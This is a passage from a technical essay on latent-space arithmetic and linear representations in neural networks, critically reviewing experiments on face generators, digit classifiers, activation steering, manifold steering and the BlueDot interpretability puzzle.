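Radford and colleagues averaged the vectors of three faces for each term because using one face gave unstable results. The faces were of different people, and a single input vector also determines hair, pose, lighting and background. Subtracting the vector for one neutral woman from the vector for one smiling woman therefore includes every other difference between the two pictures.

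Vector length may explain why three faces can be enough. If the entries of the input vectors are independent and centred on zero, and the shared concepts account for little of their length, then combining three single vectors gives a result roughly √3 (about 1.7) times as long as a normal input. The generator never received inputs like this in training. Averaging three vectors for each term divides the length by √3, which brings it back to normal.

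These vectors also differ from the activation vectors of the earlier sections because they are the generator's inputs, and their entries are random rather than learned. Training shaped the mapping from those inputs to images, so the face results are evidence that, under this mapping, some input directions have a consistent effect on the image.

### Two faces and their sum

In *Adapters as Data* (2026), Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues applied latent arithmetic to network weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a fixed image generator draw one particular face. The team trained an autoencoder to compress each adapter's 99,648 weights into a latent vector of 79,872 numbers and then reconstruct the weights from it. They combined the latent vectors of two faces, A and B, decoded each result into a new adapter and generated a picture with it, always using the same prompt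 and random seed.

The midpoint (A + B)/2 gave a clean blend of the two people. The differences A - B and B - A removed one person's features from the other. A + B/2 gave a slight influence of B, and A + 2B gave a strong one. Only the sum A + B failed to give a sensible face.

Grävinghoff and colleagues attribute this failure to the sum leaving the natural range of the latent vectors. This can't be the whole explanation, though it is a reasonable guess, since the sum doubles whatever the two faces share and the midpoint avoids the problem. A + 2B reportedly worked, even though it triples what the faces share and, if A and B are equally long, is longer than A + B whatever the angle between them. The researchers judged the results by eye and give no scores, so their results don't establish what went wrong. They also blended the raw adapter weights in different proportions, and the transition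 looked much the same, so a smooth blend is not evidence that the learned latent space has a special structure.

Regression on about 5,700 labelled adapters gave a direction for editing each named attribute. Moving along the directions for "male" and "eyeglasses" changed the faces clearly, while the direction for "oval face" had almost no visible effect. The clearer edits came from directions with a higher AUC on held-out adapters. The "male" direction changed hair length, jawline and facial hair together. Those features are also correlated in the data, so neither the regression nor the picture can separate them.

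### Selected examples and complete tests

A convincing picture shows that at least one sum has the described result, but not how often such sums work or how close they come to the right vector. An image decoder can hide errors, much as the nearest-word rule does. When Grävinghoff and colleagues added random noise to latent vectors, at three quarters of the vectors' overall standard deviation, the people in the pictures were still clearly recognizable. An arithmetic result could be about as far from its target and still look right.

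Mikolov and colleagues presented their selected word examples well. They printed the errors, such as "tapas" as the French counterpart to Japan's sushi, along with the successes, and stated that the list would score only about 60 per cent under their exact-match rule. Readers can't calculate a similar score from a few example images of faces.

In *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, Haim and McNamee (2026) ran a complete test with controls on images. They used ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. They passed both grids through image networks trained on other pictures and subtracted the first grid's vector from the second's. They then checked whether each difference vector was closest to the average for its own rule, using 500 pairs of grids for each of 794 rules.

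The two trained networks identified the rule in about 87 per cent of cases, compared with 0.13 per cent for random guessing. But an untrained network scored 38 per cent and differences between the raw pixels scored 44 per cent, so much of the success did not depend on learned features. Colour explained part of the rest. When Haim and McNamee recoloured the grids being classified, the trained networks' scores fell to between 58 and 60 per cent and the controls' scores to between 14 and 28 per cent.

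Haim and McNamee also measured the angle between a rule's average difference vector and the difference vector of a new pair. The untrained network's vectors were as well aligned as those of the trained networks. Parallel difference vectors can therefore come straight from the images, for example when a rule always adds the same red square in the same place. The trained networks differed only when Haim and McNamee scrambled the cells of the correct answer, keeping its size and colours. This turned the difference vector away by 15 to 19 degrees in the trained networks, compared with 5 to 7 degrees in the untrained ones and 3 to 5 degrees for pixels.

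## Adding difference vectors to digit classifiers

Comparing difference vectors shows how a layer arranges its inputs, but not whether later layers can use an edited vector. Testing this requires adding a difference vector while the network runs and looking at the output. A group called Team Shard did this with GPT-2 XL, a language model from OpenAI, and changed what the model wrote about with very little effect on how well it predicted text in general. Garrett Baker's series *Isolating Vector Additions* examines what properties a network needs for such edits to work, using two small classifiers of handwritten digits.

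### Ninety vectors in each network

The first network is a multilayer perceptron with 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 512 neurons each, and ten outputs called logits, one score per digit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit, averaged over images. Before any edit, the loss on the test images was 0.089.

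To make the vector "3 - 1", Baker recorded one layer's activation vectors for the first 3 and the first 1 in the training set, then subtracted the 1's vector from the 3's. Baker added the result, with a coefficient of 1, to the activation vector of every test image, and did the same for every other pair of digits. The loss for each vector leaves out images of the subtracted digit, which the edit is supposed to change. The loss for 3 - 1 therefore measures how well the network still recognizes every digit except 1.

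The second network has a residual block, which adds its input to its output, in place of the second hidden layer. Baker was confident that the edits would work there.

The difference vectors had similar effects in both networks. Adding the 3 - 1 vector shifted predictions for images of 1 towards 3. In the first network, every vector Baker tested made the subtracted digit less likely and the added digit more likely on images of the subtracted digit. But the edits also badly impaired recognition of the other digits.

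| Vector | Loss, first network | Loss, residual network |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| 3 - 1 | 12.7 | 25.1 |
| 1 - 3 | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| 5 - 2 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| 6 - 3 | 17.9 | 28.0 |
| 2 - 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 - 7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Average of all combinations | 7.4 | 6.31 |

Baker's posts also call these numbers "perplexity". Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss and can't be less than 1, so a value of 0.089 has to be a loss.

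A network that gave every digit a probability of 10 per cent would have a loss of 2.3. In the first network, 68 of the 90 vectors raised the loss above that, as did 69 of the 90 in the second. The average losses slightly understate the damage because they include ten combinations in which both images are the same and the vector is zero. Without those combinations, the averages are 8.2 and 7.0. But a few very confident mistakes can raise the loss a lot, and Baker gives no accuracy figures, so it's unclear how many images the networks got wrong.

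The choice of added image mattered more than that of the subtracted one. In the residual network, the average loss ranged from 2.7 to 15.9 depending on the added digit, but only from 5.5 to 9.1 depending on the subtracted digit. Adding a 3 raised the loss most in both networks, and adding an 8 raised it least. The experiment used only one image per digit, so the result for 3 could reflect 3s in general or that particular image.

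### Every image gets the same shift

Baker published the code of the residual network, and it shows that the vector enters after the residual block, just before the final linear layer. Baker's posts don't work out what follows from this, but the algebra is short. Let h(x) be the activation vector of image x at that point, W the final layer's weights and c its biases, so that the logits are z(x) = W h(x) + c. If a and b are the two source images, the edited network outputs

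W(h(x) + h(a) - h(b)) + c = z(x) + z(a) - z(b).

The edit shifts the logits of every image by the same ten numbers, the logits of image a minus those of image b. It therefore multiplies the probability of each digit k by p(k | a) / p(k | b) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Here is an invented example with four of the ten digits.

| | Logit for 1 | Logit for 3 | Logit for 4 | Logit for 9 | Answer |
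|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source image of 3 | -4 | 12 | -6 | 2 | 3 |
| Source image of 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | -1 | 1 |
| Shift, 3 - 1 | -14 | 12 | -7 | 3 | |
| Another 1, before | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Another 1, after | -5 | 13 | -5 | 3 | 3 |
| A 4, before | 1 | -3 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| A 4, after | -13 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

The edit turns the second 1 into a 3, as intended. It also turns the 4 into a 3 and raises the loss on that image from 0.003 to 5.3. The probability of a 9 rises from 0.2 to 27 per cent, although neither source image is a 9. Baker saw the same effect in the residual network, where the 3 - 1 vector made images of 4 look much more like 9s, and found other cases where a seemingly random digit became the most likely answer. A fixed shift can easily do this because it changes all ten logits, not only those for 3 and 1.

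The damage doesn't depend on such quirks. Suppose every image had a logit of 10 for its own digit and 0 for all others. With a coefficient of 1, the 3 - 1 vector would add 10 to the logit for 3 and subtract 10 from the logit for 1. Images of 1 would then have exactly the logits of a 3, but an image of 4 would have a logit of 10 for both 4 and 3. The other digits would tie with 3 in the same way, and any source image that the network recognized more confidently than usual would turn them into 3s.

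The success on images of 1 isn't strong evidence of a "3" feature either. For another 1, x, the edited logits are z(a) + (z(x) - z(b)), which are the logits of the source 3 plus the difference between the logits of two 1s. The network will classify x as a 3 as long as that difference is small compared with the source image's margin for 3. A classifier trained to give all 1s similar logits will usually meet this condition, whether or not its hidden layer contains a "3" feature.

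It is also unclear what the right answer for the 4 would be. "King" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen", but a 4 plus a 3 minus a 1 has no corresponding answer. If digits are additive features, the edited vector should represent both a 4 and a 3, and softmax has to divide the probability between them. Baker's loss counts only "4" as correct. The breakdown in the residual network is therefore compatible with perfectly additive features and doesn't show that latent arithmetic failed there.

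### Where the vector enters

The first network is a better test because Baker also tried the 3 - 1 vector at five positions. The losses were 7.80 at position 0, 12.69 at positions 1 and 2, and 17.01 at positions 3 and 4.

The repeated values make sense if the positions follow the network's five operations in order: linear, ReLU, linear, ReLU, linear. Adding a difference vector before a linear layer has the same effect as adding the corresponding difference after it, for the same reason as in the derivation above. Positions 1 and 2 are on either side of the second linear layer, and positions 3 and 4 are on either side of the last one. At positions 3 and 4, the edit again adds a fixed vector to the logits.

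Position 0 comes after the first linear layer but before its ReLU, so the edit there gives the same result as adding the pixels of the 3 to the input image and subtracting the pixels of the 1. The mildest of the five edits was therefore pixel arithmetic, which needs no learned features. Only positions 1 and 2 test a hidden representation that still has to pass through a ReLU.

Baker chose position 0 for the full set of vectors because it gave the lowest loss for 3 - 1. But the full table lists a loss of 12.7 for that vector, which is the value for positions 1 and 2, so the table's losses may come from a later position than the text states. If so, the table is more informative than its description suggests. A fixed shift alone can't explain the damage at positions 1 and 2, because the second ReLU makes the effect depend on the image.

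### Baker's hypothesis and the objections to it

Baker's main hypothesis after the second experiment was that the architecture matters less than how complex the task is and how advanced the network's internal model of it is. On this view, a language model tolerates vector addition because it has learned much more about the world than a digit classifier needs to.

The residual network experiment does not rule out the architecture as an explanation. The network's residual connection comes before the edit, so it may have influenced which vectors the layer produces, but it did not process the edited ones. A fair test would add the vector before one or more residual blocks. Even then, a residual connection would only carry the added vector forward unchanged alongside the block's own output, and the nonlinear parts could still respond to it unexpectedly.

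Digit classification may also be less simple than it looks. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers reported an unsuccessful search for stroke features. They described a digit classifier as something like a minimal example of a real network that they still didn't understand.

Readers of the second post questioned the measure more than the explanation. One pointed out that the added vector is meant to bias the network away from digit b and towards digit a, so a higher loss is to be expected, and that the plots did show probability moving that way. Baker agreed, but replied that similar edits had hardly affected GPT-2 XL's loss and that the digit edits also had odd effects on digits outside the pair. A researcher who had worked on the GPT-2 XL edits had predicted an 85 per cent chance that the additions would work in the residual network, and then explained that "work" meant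 turning 1s into 3s. The additions had already done this in the first network, which the researcher thought was not trivial because different images of 1 have different activation vectors. Baker removed the prediction from the post because it did not cover the other digits.

This disagreement comes from not distinguishing whether an edit has its intended effect on the inputs it targets from whether it also affects other inputs. Baker's loss measures only the effect on other inputs.

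### Missing controls

The most obvious control is to add the vector with a smaller coefficient. In the invented example, with half the vector added, the network still classifies the second 1 as a 3, with a probability of 99 per cent, and now classifies the 4 correctly, with a probability of 73 per cent. With the ideal logits, any coefficient between 0.5 and 1 turns 1s into 3s and leaves every other digit correctly labelled. Real logits are less regular, so some pairs of digits may have no such range. Baker tested only a coefficient of 1, the upper end of the ideal range, so the experiments can't show whether a range exists for real logits.

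Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes a suitable way to report the results. The team varied the coefficient of a vector in a language model and plotted how often the output contained words on the intended topic against the loss on ordinary text. For the digit classifiers, the equivalents would be the share of 1s classified as 3s and the accuracy on the remaining digits.

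Class averages would replace the two source images with the mean activation vectors of all 3s and all 1s. Averaging several examples helped with image generators and is common in language models. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), for example, describes vectors made from 50 texts with a concept and 50 without it. For the digits, averages would show whether 3s in general do so much damage or only the first 3 in the training set. The residual network would still have a fixed shift, equal to the average logits of 3s minus the average logits of 1s.

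Adding random vectors of the same length would test whether the size of the edit alone causes the damage. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a random vector should change the logits much less than a vector chosen to separate two digits. If the network still classified the other digits correctly after random edits, the damage would have to come from the difference vector's direction, which also makes the edit work on 1s.

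Baker always subtracted one digit and added another in a single step. Subtracting the 1 without adding a 3 would separate the two effects. The large differences between added digits suggest that the addition causes most of the harm. A more careful subtraction would remove only the part of each image's vector h that lies along the 1 direction, by subtracting (h · u)u, where u is that direction scaled to length 1. An image of 4 whose vector is nearly orthogonal to u would then hardly change.

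### An edit that depends on the input

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) study edits to the input of a final softmax layer, the same position used in the residual network. In their example of an ideal edit, a language model is completing "He is my", and changing male to female moves the probability of "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". Adding a fixed vector often doesn't achieve this. When they steered an image-matching model from "cat" to "dog", a picture containing both animals temporarily became the best match for "a photo of one cat". A 4 that the network partly classifies as a 3 is a similar case.

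Their alternative, dual steering, starts with the average of the output vectors (the rows of W, in the digit classifier), weighted by the probability the network assigns to each. It adds a linear probe's direction to this average and then finds the hidden vector that would produce the new average. Because the probabilities differ between inputs, the resulting change to the hidden vector does too.

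Park and colleagues prove that, among all edits that reach a chosen probe score, this edit changes the output distribution least, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. If the probabilities also split cleanly into a part for the concept and a part for everything else, the edit preserves the second part as well as possible. The proof assumes a probe that gives the concept's probability exactly, and it doesn't cover difference vectors between pairs of inputs, which are closer to what Baker used. For those vectors, the corresponding measure of change includes a term that shrinks when probability moves to words outside the pairs, such as "friend", so minimizing the measure can favour unwanted side effects.

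### A car on a curved path

A fixed vector can also fail on the input it came from if the feature follows a curve. Suppose a layer represents a car's position along a road by points on a half circle, with the left end at (1, 0), the middle at (0, 1) and the right end at (-1, 0). The step from left to middle is (-1, 1) and the step from middle to right is (-1, -1). These steps are at right angles, so parallelism is 0. The straight line from the left end to the right end passes through (0, 0), which is equally far from every point on the half circle, so it gives later layers no information about the car's position.

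A linear probe would not reveal the problem. When positions are spread evenly along the half circle, the first coordinate alone explains about 99 per cent of the variance in position. At (0, 0) the probe outputs "middle", which is the result someone moving the car halfway would hope for.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar arrangement in a small network trained to predict the next video frame of "mountain car", a standard control problem in which a car must build momentum to leave a valley. An encoder turns each frame into a vector of 64 numbers, a recurrent layer combines this vector with the driver's action, and a decoder outputs the change to the next frame. The encoder's vectors lie along a curve ordered by the car's position. The curve bends back on itself, so the wall at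 one end of the track and the goal at the other have neighbouring vectors. Even so, linear probes explain about 95 per cent of the variance in position and 90 per cent in velocity.

Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the vectors within each of 100 narrow ranges of position and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the encoder's vector from position -0.4 to position 0.4 in 20 steps, once in a straight line and once along the curve. Along the curve, the decoded frames show the car driving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car blurs or its position becomes unclear, and then it jumps to its destination. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, which presents the same experiment to general readers, adds that some straight paths cross another part of the curve, where the car appears at an unrelated position.

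The decoded frames are the best evidence, although the paper shows them for only one pair of positions and leaves readers to compare them by eye. The numerical results are weaker than they look. Distances along the curve correlate almost perfectly (0.996) with distances between the network's "output distributions" over positions, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the researchers calculated those distributions from how close each encoder vector is to points on the fitted curve, not from the decoded frames, so much of the agreement follows from how the distributions were defined. The same problem affects a second test, in which they searched for vectors that would produce a natural sequence of distributions and recovered a path close to the curve.

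Wurgaft and colleagues also report smoother transitions along curves than along straight lines in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance between weekdays. However, the straight-line edit replaced the model's whole running vector, while the curved edit replaced only its 64 main components and kept the rest of each prompt's vector. Some of the advantage could come from keeping the rest of the vector rather than from following the curve.

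Fitting a curved path also requires more information than computing a difference vector. The researchers knew the car's position in every frame, so they could order the averages before fitting the curve. Digits have no natural order, so it isn't obvious what curve should lead from 1 to 3. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* accepts that a straight line works when the concept lies on one. Curvature can't explain the damage in Baker's residual network either. Only a linear layer follows the edit there, so the logits change linearly along the vector and can't behave unpredictably partway.

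## A small classifier with one feature that no single direction reads

In the digit classifiers, adding "3 - 1" at least moved images of 1 towards 3. Such an edit requires the two classes to have different average activation vectors. In 2026 BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, released a network in which one of eight features doesn't meet this condition. Readers of BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* had to find this feature and explain how the network represents it. More than a hundred people sent in correct solutions.

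A fixed, ready-made encoder called MiniLM turns each short text into a vector of 384 numbers, and a five-layer perceptron turns that vector into eight probabilities. Six are for mentions of a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a body part. The other two are for whether the text is a question and for its sentiment. A text can have several features, as in "Should I eat pizza?", which is a question and mentions a food. The network gets each feature right more than 95 per cent of the time. The puzzle concerns the activation vectors after the third ReLU, in a layer of 64 neurons.

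BlueDot presented the network as an exception to how most networks represent features. The example can therefore show that a trained network is able to store a feature that no single direction reads, but not how often networks do so.

### From a failed probe to one axis

One solver trained two probes for each feature on this layer: a linear probe and a small perceptron with one hidden layer. For seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For "country", the linear probe scored 0.487, no better than chance, while the perceptron scored 0.987.

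The layer had to contain the information, because the later layers compute "country" from these 64 numbers alone. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) states that, in general, a low score shows that one family of probes reads a feature poorly, not that the feature is absent or has no effect on the output. Lee and colleagues treat linear probes as a test of whether a network represents a feature linearly, and "country" fails that test.

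Before trying more complicated explanations, the solver tested whether "country" was just a combination of other labels, such as "food or person but not both". It compared the country label with three logical combinations (and, or, exclusive or) of every pair of the other seven features. The best of these 63 combinations matched the country label 51.2 per cent of the time, so "country" is a separate feature.

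The solver next tested whether texts that mention a country form one cluster away from the rest. If they did, assigning each text to the class with the nearer average vector should work, but this was right 49.5 per cent of the time. The method fails whenever the two averages coincide, including when one class forms a tight ball in the middle of the other, so the result doesn't establish the solver's conclusion that the country texts have no common centre.

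Vector length did better, with an AUC of 0.79 for the absence of a country when texts were ranked from longest to shortest vector. Activation vectors for country texts tended to be shorter. But length depends on all directions, so other features can hide a difference that is obvious along one axis. Suppose only the first coordinate depends on whether a text has a country, and it is 1 with a country and 3 without. A country text at (1, 4) has a length of 4.1, which is longer than a text without a country at (3, 0), whose length is 3.

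This suggested a quadratic probe, which gives each activation vector x the score

xᵀAx + w · x + b,

where A is a symmetric matrix. Besides the entries of x, the probe can use their squares and the products of any two. On all 64 neurons it would need 2,145 coefficients, so the solver first reduced the vectors to their eight main principal components, which brings the number down to 45. In larger networks some reduction is hard to avoid. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a full quadratic probe took 44 minutes to train on 512 dimensions and didn't converge within the available computing budget on 768.

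The quadratic probe reached an AUC of 0.973 with eight components, compared with 0.86 with two and 0.99 with about twelve. Restricting the probe to a few components would have failed if "country" had depended on a direction along which the activations hardly vary.

The eigenvectors of A show which directions the probe relies on, as they did for the bilinear layers, although here A comes from a probe fitted to activations rather than from the network's weights. The eigenvalues were

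-8.47, -2.58, -0.93, -0.83, -0.52, -0.46, -0.07 and 0.70.

The first eigenvalue has by far the largest magnitude. Because it is negative, the "country" score falls as a text moves away from zero in either direction along the corresponding eigenvector. An eigenvalue's size also depends on how widely the activations spread along its axis, so testing the axis directly gives better evidence. Position along this axis alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.944, most of what the full quadratic probe achieved.

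The solver then compared the axis with the linear probes for the other seven features. The axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the "food" probe, and its similarity with each of the others was at most 0.39 in absolute value. The square of the "food" probe's dot product with the activation vector predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976, slightly better than the quadratic probe.

Texts that mention a food lie on the positive side of the axis, and the others lie on the negative side. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero on both sides, and the rest lie farther out, so the distance from zero shows whether a text mentions a country.

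### Two averages in the same place

Four points are enough to show what this does to latent arithmetic. The positions are invented, but they follow the pattern the solver found.

| Text | Position on the axis |
|---|---|
| food, no country | 3 |
| food, country | 1 |
| no food, country | -1 |
| no food, no country | -3 |

The average position with a country is (1 - 1)/2 = 0, and without one it is (3 - 3)/2 = 0, so the difference between the averages is also 0. More examples would not help, because averaging itself removes the feature.

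The cancellation requires "food" to be equally common in both groups. Among 1,500 texts that the solver counted, 365 of the 746 country texts and 386 of the 754 others mentioned a food. With the positions above, these slightly unequal proportions give a difference of -0.09, less than a twentieth of the distance between neighbouring points. Scaling this difference up and adding it to other texts would mostly subtract "food".

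Comparing only texts that mention a food avoids the cancellation. The step from no country to country is then 1 - 3 = -2. Among texts without a food it is -1 - (-3) = 2, which has the same length and the opposite direction. The -2 step therefore has a different effect at each of the four points:

| Starting text | Result of adding -2 | Meaning of the new position |
|---|---|---|
| food, no country (3) | 1 | food, country |
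| food, country (1) | -1 | no food, country |
| no food, country (-1) | -3 | no food, no country |
| no food, no country (-3) | -5 | no food, no country |

Only the first edit works as intended. The second removes the food, the third removes the country, and the last moves the text farther from the region for "country".

In the four-term form, let s be +1 for texts with a country and -1 for the rest, and let c be the same for "food". The position is then 2c - sc. "Country" has no vector of its own (a = 0) and appears only in the interaction with "food" (d = -1), so its parallelism is -1. An earlier example had the same four positions, 3, 1, -1 and -3, but its arithmetic was exact and its parallelism was 1. Its loops were at 3 and -1, and swapping "loop" and "no loop" among the blue pictures alone would turn it into this example.

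The four points also show that a linear probe's apparent success depends on the measure. The AUC for "country" is exactly 0.5, because each country text lies above one of the texts without a country and below the other. But labelling everything above a threshold of -2 as "country" gets three of the four points right. A linear probe trained by logistic regression wouldn't normally find this threshold, because its best fit here gives every text a probability of 50 per cent.

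*Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*, another solver's account, reports that the linear probe had an accuracy of 0.43 at this layer, which is worse than guessing. When the averages are nearly equal, a probe's direction depends on small accidental imbalances in the training texts. If the training and test texts together are balanced, the test texts must have the opposite imbalance, which could explain the low score.

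The later layers have no such difficulty, because two ReLU neurons can measure distance from zero. For a position p,

ReLU(p - 2) + ReLU(-p - 2)

is 1 at 3 and -3, and 0 at 1 and -1. The toy networks that computed absolute values used the same trick with two neurons per feature. After one more layer, according to *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle*, a linear probe reads "country" with an accuracy of 0.96. It also does so in the layer before, with 0.99. So "country" lacks a direction of its own at only one point in the network, and a researcher who had probed a neighbouring layer would have found nothing odd.

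### A line, a dartboard and an exclusive or

Solvers agreed on the feature but described its geometry differently. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* calls it a "pure XOR with food". XOR, or exclusive or, is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Moving up the axis turns "no country" into "country" if the text mentions no food, and "country" into "no country" if it does. This is consistent with the failed search for logical combinations, because that search compared "country" with pairs of other labels, while one of the two inputs here is a position within the layer.

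One check of this description multiplies each text's position along a "country" axis by +1 or -1, depending on whether the text mentions a food. In the example, the positions become 3, 1, 1 and 3, so one threshold separates the classes. With the real activations, this raised a linear probe's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a nonlinear probe on the whole layer.

Another solver trained probes that compressed the 64 neuron activations into one or two numbers before predicting "country". Accuracy was 0.947 with one number and 0.973 with two, compared with 0.967 for a probe on all 64 neurons. In a plot of the two numbers, texts with a country formed four small groups near the centre and the others lay a little farther out, so "country" depended on distance from the centre. Direction from the centre predicted "food" with an accuracy of 0.983 and sentiment with 0.980, but "country"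 with only 0.463.

The plane fits the results better than the line, though the line is a good approximation. Adding a second dimension halves the error rate, from 5.3 to 2.7 per cent. The solver also found the plane without using a probe, by computing the change to each activation vector that would move the network's own "country" output fastest. Two dimensions contained 97.3 per cent of the variation in these changes, and the plane they span overlapped strongly with the probe's (0.76 on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18).

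The network's own boundary for "country" is an ellipse, and the quadratic probe also implies one. If the probe's second eigenvector is the other direction in the plane, the two largest eigenvalues describe an ellipse about 1.8 times as long as it is wide, narrowest along the axis close to "food". The texts aren't spread evenly in circles either. If country texts were spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the others around a circle of radius 3, many of the outer texts would lie near zero on any single axis, and distance from zero along that axis would have an AUC of only about 0.86. The measured values of 0.944 and 0.976 fit separate groups of texts that lie mostly to the left and right. Sentiment also affects where a text lies, so the word "pure" in "pure XOR with food" is slightly too strong.

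### Testing whether the output depends on the shape

The solver who described the dartboard tested whether the later layers use distance from the centre by moving activation vectors towards or away from it, keeping their direction in the plane and the other 62 dimensions unchanged. For texts without a country, moving the vectors inwards made the network answer "country" in 82.1 per cent of cases. For country texts, moving them outwards removed that answer in 99.2 per cent. The other seven answers changed in only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of cases.

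These edits work where adding a fixed vector fails, because they multiply. In the four-point example, dividing the position by three takes 3 to 1 and -3 to -1, which adds a country to both texts without changing "food". The same rule works for every text, but the vector it adds depends on the text's starting position.

The solver also replaced every text's position in the plane with the average position. Accuracy on "country" fell to 0.501, so the network had no other usable copy of it. Accuracy on the other seven features fell by at most about two percentage points, even though "food" and sentiment are easy to read from the plane. The network must have enough information about those two elsewhere in the layer, so "food" doesn't depend only on the axis it shares with "country".

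A participant who retrained the network got the opposite result, a feature that was present but almost unused. In one version, three of the 64 neurons were trained to place texts that mentioned a country near the centre of a sphere and other texts farther out. After training, distance from the centre identified country texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998.

To test whether the output depended on these neurons, the participant replaced their three values with a point from the inner region and then with one from the outer region, leaving the other 61 neurons unchanged. The logit for "country" differed by only 0.0188 on average between the two replacements. A change of that size would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 50.5 per cent.

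In an earlier version of the same network, before training had sorted the texts by distance, the three neurons had an AUC of 0.20 and the edit moved the logit by 0.0187. Training then placed the label almost perfectly in these neurons, but the edit's effect on the output barely changed. A separate probe could also read "country" from the other 61 neurons, with an AUC of 0.9998, so the later layers did not need the three. When further training rewarded the network for responding to those three neurons, the same edit moved the logit by about 3.1, which shows that the test can detect when the network uses them.

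A second version, which used a tube wound into a helix, gave almost the same result, with an AUC of 0.9996 and a logit change of 0.0389. In both versions, a researcher with only the probe results and a plot of the three neurons would have had good reason to think that the network used the shape to represent countries.

### Features that nobody arranged

The puzzle's solvers knew that a linear probe would fail on one feature, but researchers who study ordinary networks usually have to check by training a nonlinear probe as well and seeing whether it does better. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) made this comparison for social biases in six language models, across 72 settings. A small perceptron beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 AUC in four settings, and a support vector machine that allows curved boundaries did so in none. The largest gain was 0.035, compared with 0.5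 for "country" in the puzzle.

Each of those probes had only 300 examples, and a flexible probe needs more data than a linear one. The nonlinear probes did worse on average, so the comparison could have missed small amounts of nonlinear structure, though a feature like "country" would probably still have stood out. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also found that linear probes were at least as accurate as quadratic ones at telling singular words from plural ones in each of three small language models.

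Both studies used features that people chose because they already had names and labels for them, rather than a random sample, and grammatical number is a natural candidate for a linear feature. Some language models use more than one dimension for a feature, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle, but each day still has a different average vector. The arrangement in the puzzle is harder to find by accident, because a search that relies on linear probes or differences between averages would show the feature as absent.

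## Competing explanations and tests in larger models

Linear probes and differences between averages both failed to detect "country" in the BlueDot network, and most successful examples of latent arithmetic rely on those two tools. A successful example could therefore reflect how networks store features, regularities already in the data, or researchers' habit of looking only for additive structure. Tests in language models help distinguish these explanations, though most of the tests are relevant to more than one.

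### What would have to be linear

The essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* argues that networks are almost completely linear inside. The evidence, which its author calls circumstantial, includes image generators with directions for sunglasses or long hair, the success of linear probes, methods that erase a concept by removing a subspace, and models that still work after their weights are averaged. Weight averaging is weak evidence about features, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough change, so averaging two similar sets of weights can work whether or not features add.

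One commenter considered the whole list a non sequitur and proposed testing directly whether the function f that a network computes is linear, by measuring how far f(kx) is from kf(x) and how far f(x + y) is from f(x) + f(y). The author replied that the claim was about addition in the latent space, not the function from input to output, which is obviously nonlinear. On this view, a nonlinear encoder turns the input into a latent vector z, addition works on z, and a nonlinear decoder turns the result into the output.

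A network that multiplies two numbers by adding their logarithms fails the commenter's check, because doubling both inputs quadruples the output. But its latent arithmetic is exact, because adding log 2 to the hidden value doubles the output for any inputs. The four-point test for an interaction vector, applied to a named layer and two named features, is therefore a better check than any test that uses only inputs and outputs. The author guesses that feature representations are about 90 per cent linear, but describes this guess as completely uncalibrated.

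### Four explanations

**A feature that lies along a direction is easy for the next layer to use**, because every layer begins by taking dot products. The essay adds that gradient-based training has trouble learning strongly nonlinear functions, and that ReLU and GELU are close to linear.

The last layer of a language model shows how much this pressure can explain. Suppose that changing the subject of a sentence from male to female multiplies the odds of "her" over "his" by 20 in every context. The logarithm of these odds is the dot product of the final hidden vector with w_her - w_his, the difference between the two words' output vectors. The change in the hidden vector must therefore have a dot product of log 20, about 3, with w_her - w_his in every context. This fixes the change's component along w_her - w_his and leaves its other components free. Each additional pair of words whose odds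 the feature multiplies by a constant factor can fix another component. The explanation thus predicts a shared component rather than an exact parallelogram, and mainly for features that affect the output.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives linear codes from a model in which hidden concepts shape both the context and the next word. It also predicts that a concept's direction among the context vectors will often match its direction among the output vectors. The pressure toward linear codes is weaker in layers further from the output. Two ReLU neurons were enough to decode "country" from its distance to zero, so a layer followed by another ReLU layer can work without a linear code.

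**The data are already additive.** On the co-occurrence account of word analogies, the parallelograms exist in tables of word counts before any training. A commenter on the essay gives a more general argument. If two distant parts of a system, A and B, are independent once a few shared variables z are known, then

log P(A, B | z) = log P(A | z) + log P(B | z).

A network that tracks log probabilities would inherit this sum. The commenter admits that the approximation is very loose and the mathematics is unfinished. If the explanation is right, additive structure should also appear in raw counts, pixels and untrained networks.

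**Linear codes tolerate interference.** Another commenter starts from the interference that superposition causes. If other features add 0.2 to a feature's value, a linear reading is wrong by 0.2 at any strength. If the reading squares the value, the error grows with strength, from 0.44 at strength 1 (1.44 instead of 1) to 1.24 at strength 3 (10.24 instead of 9).

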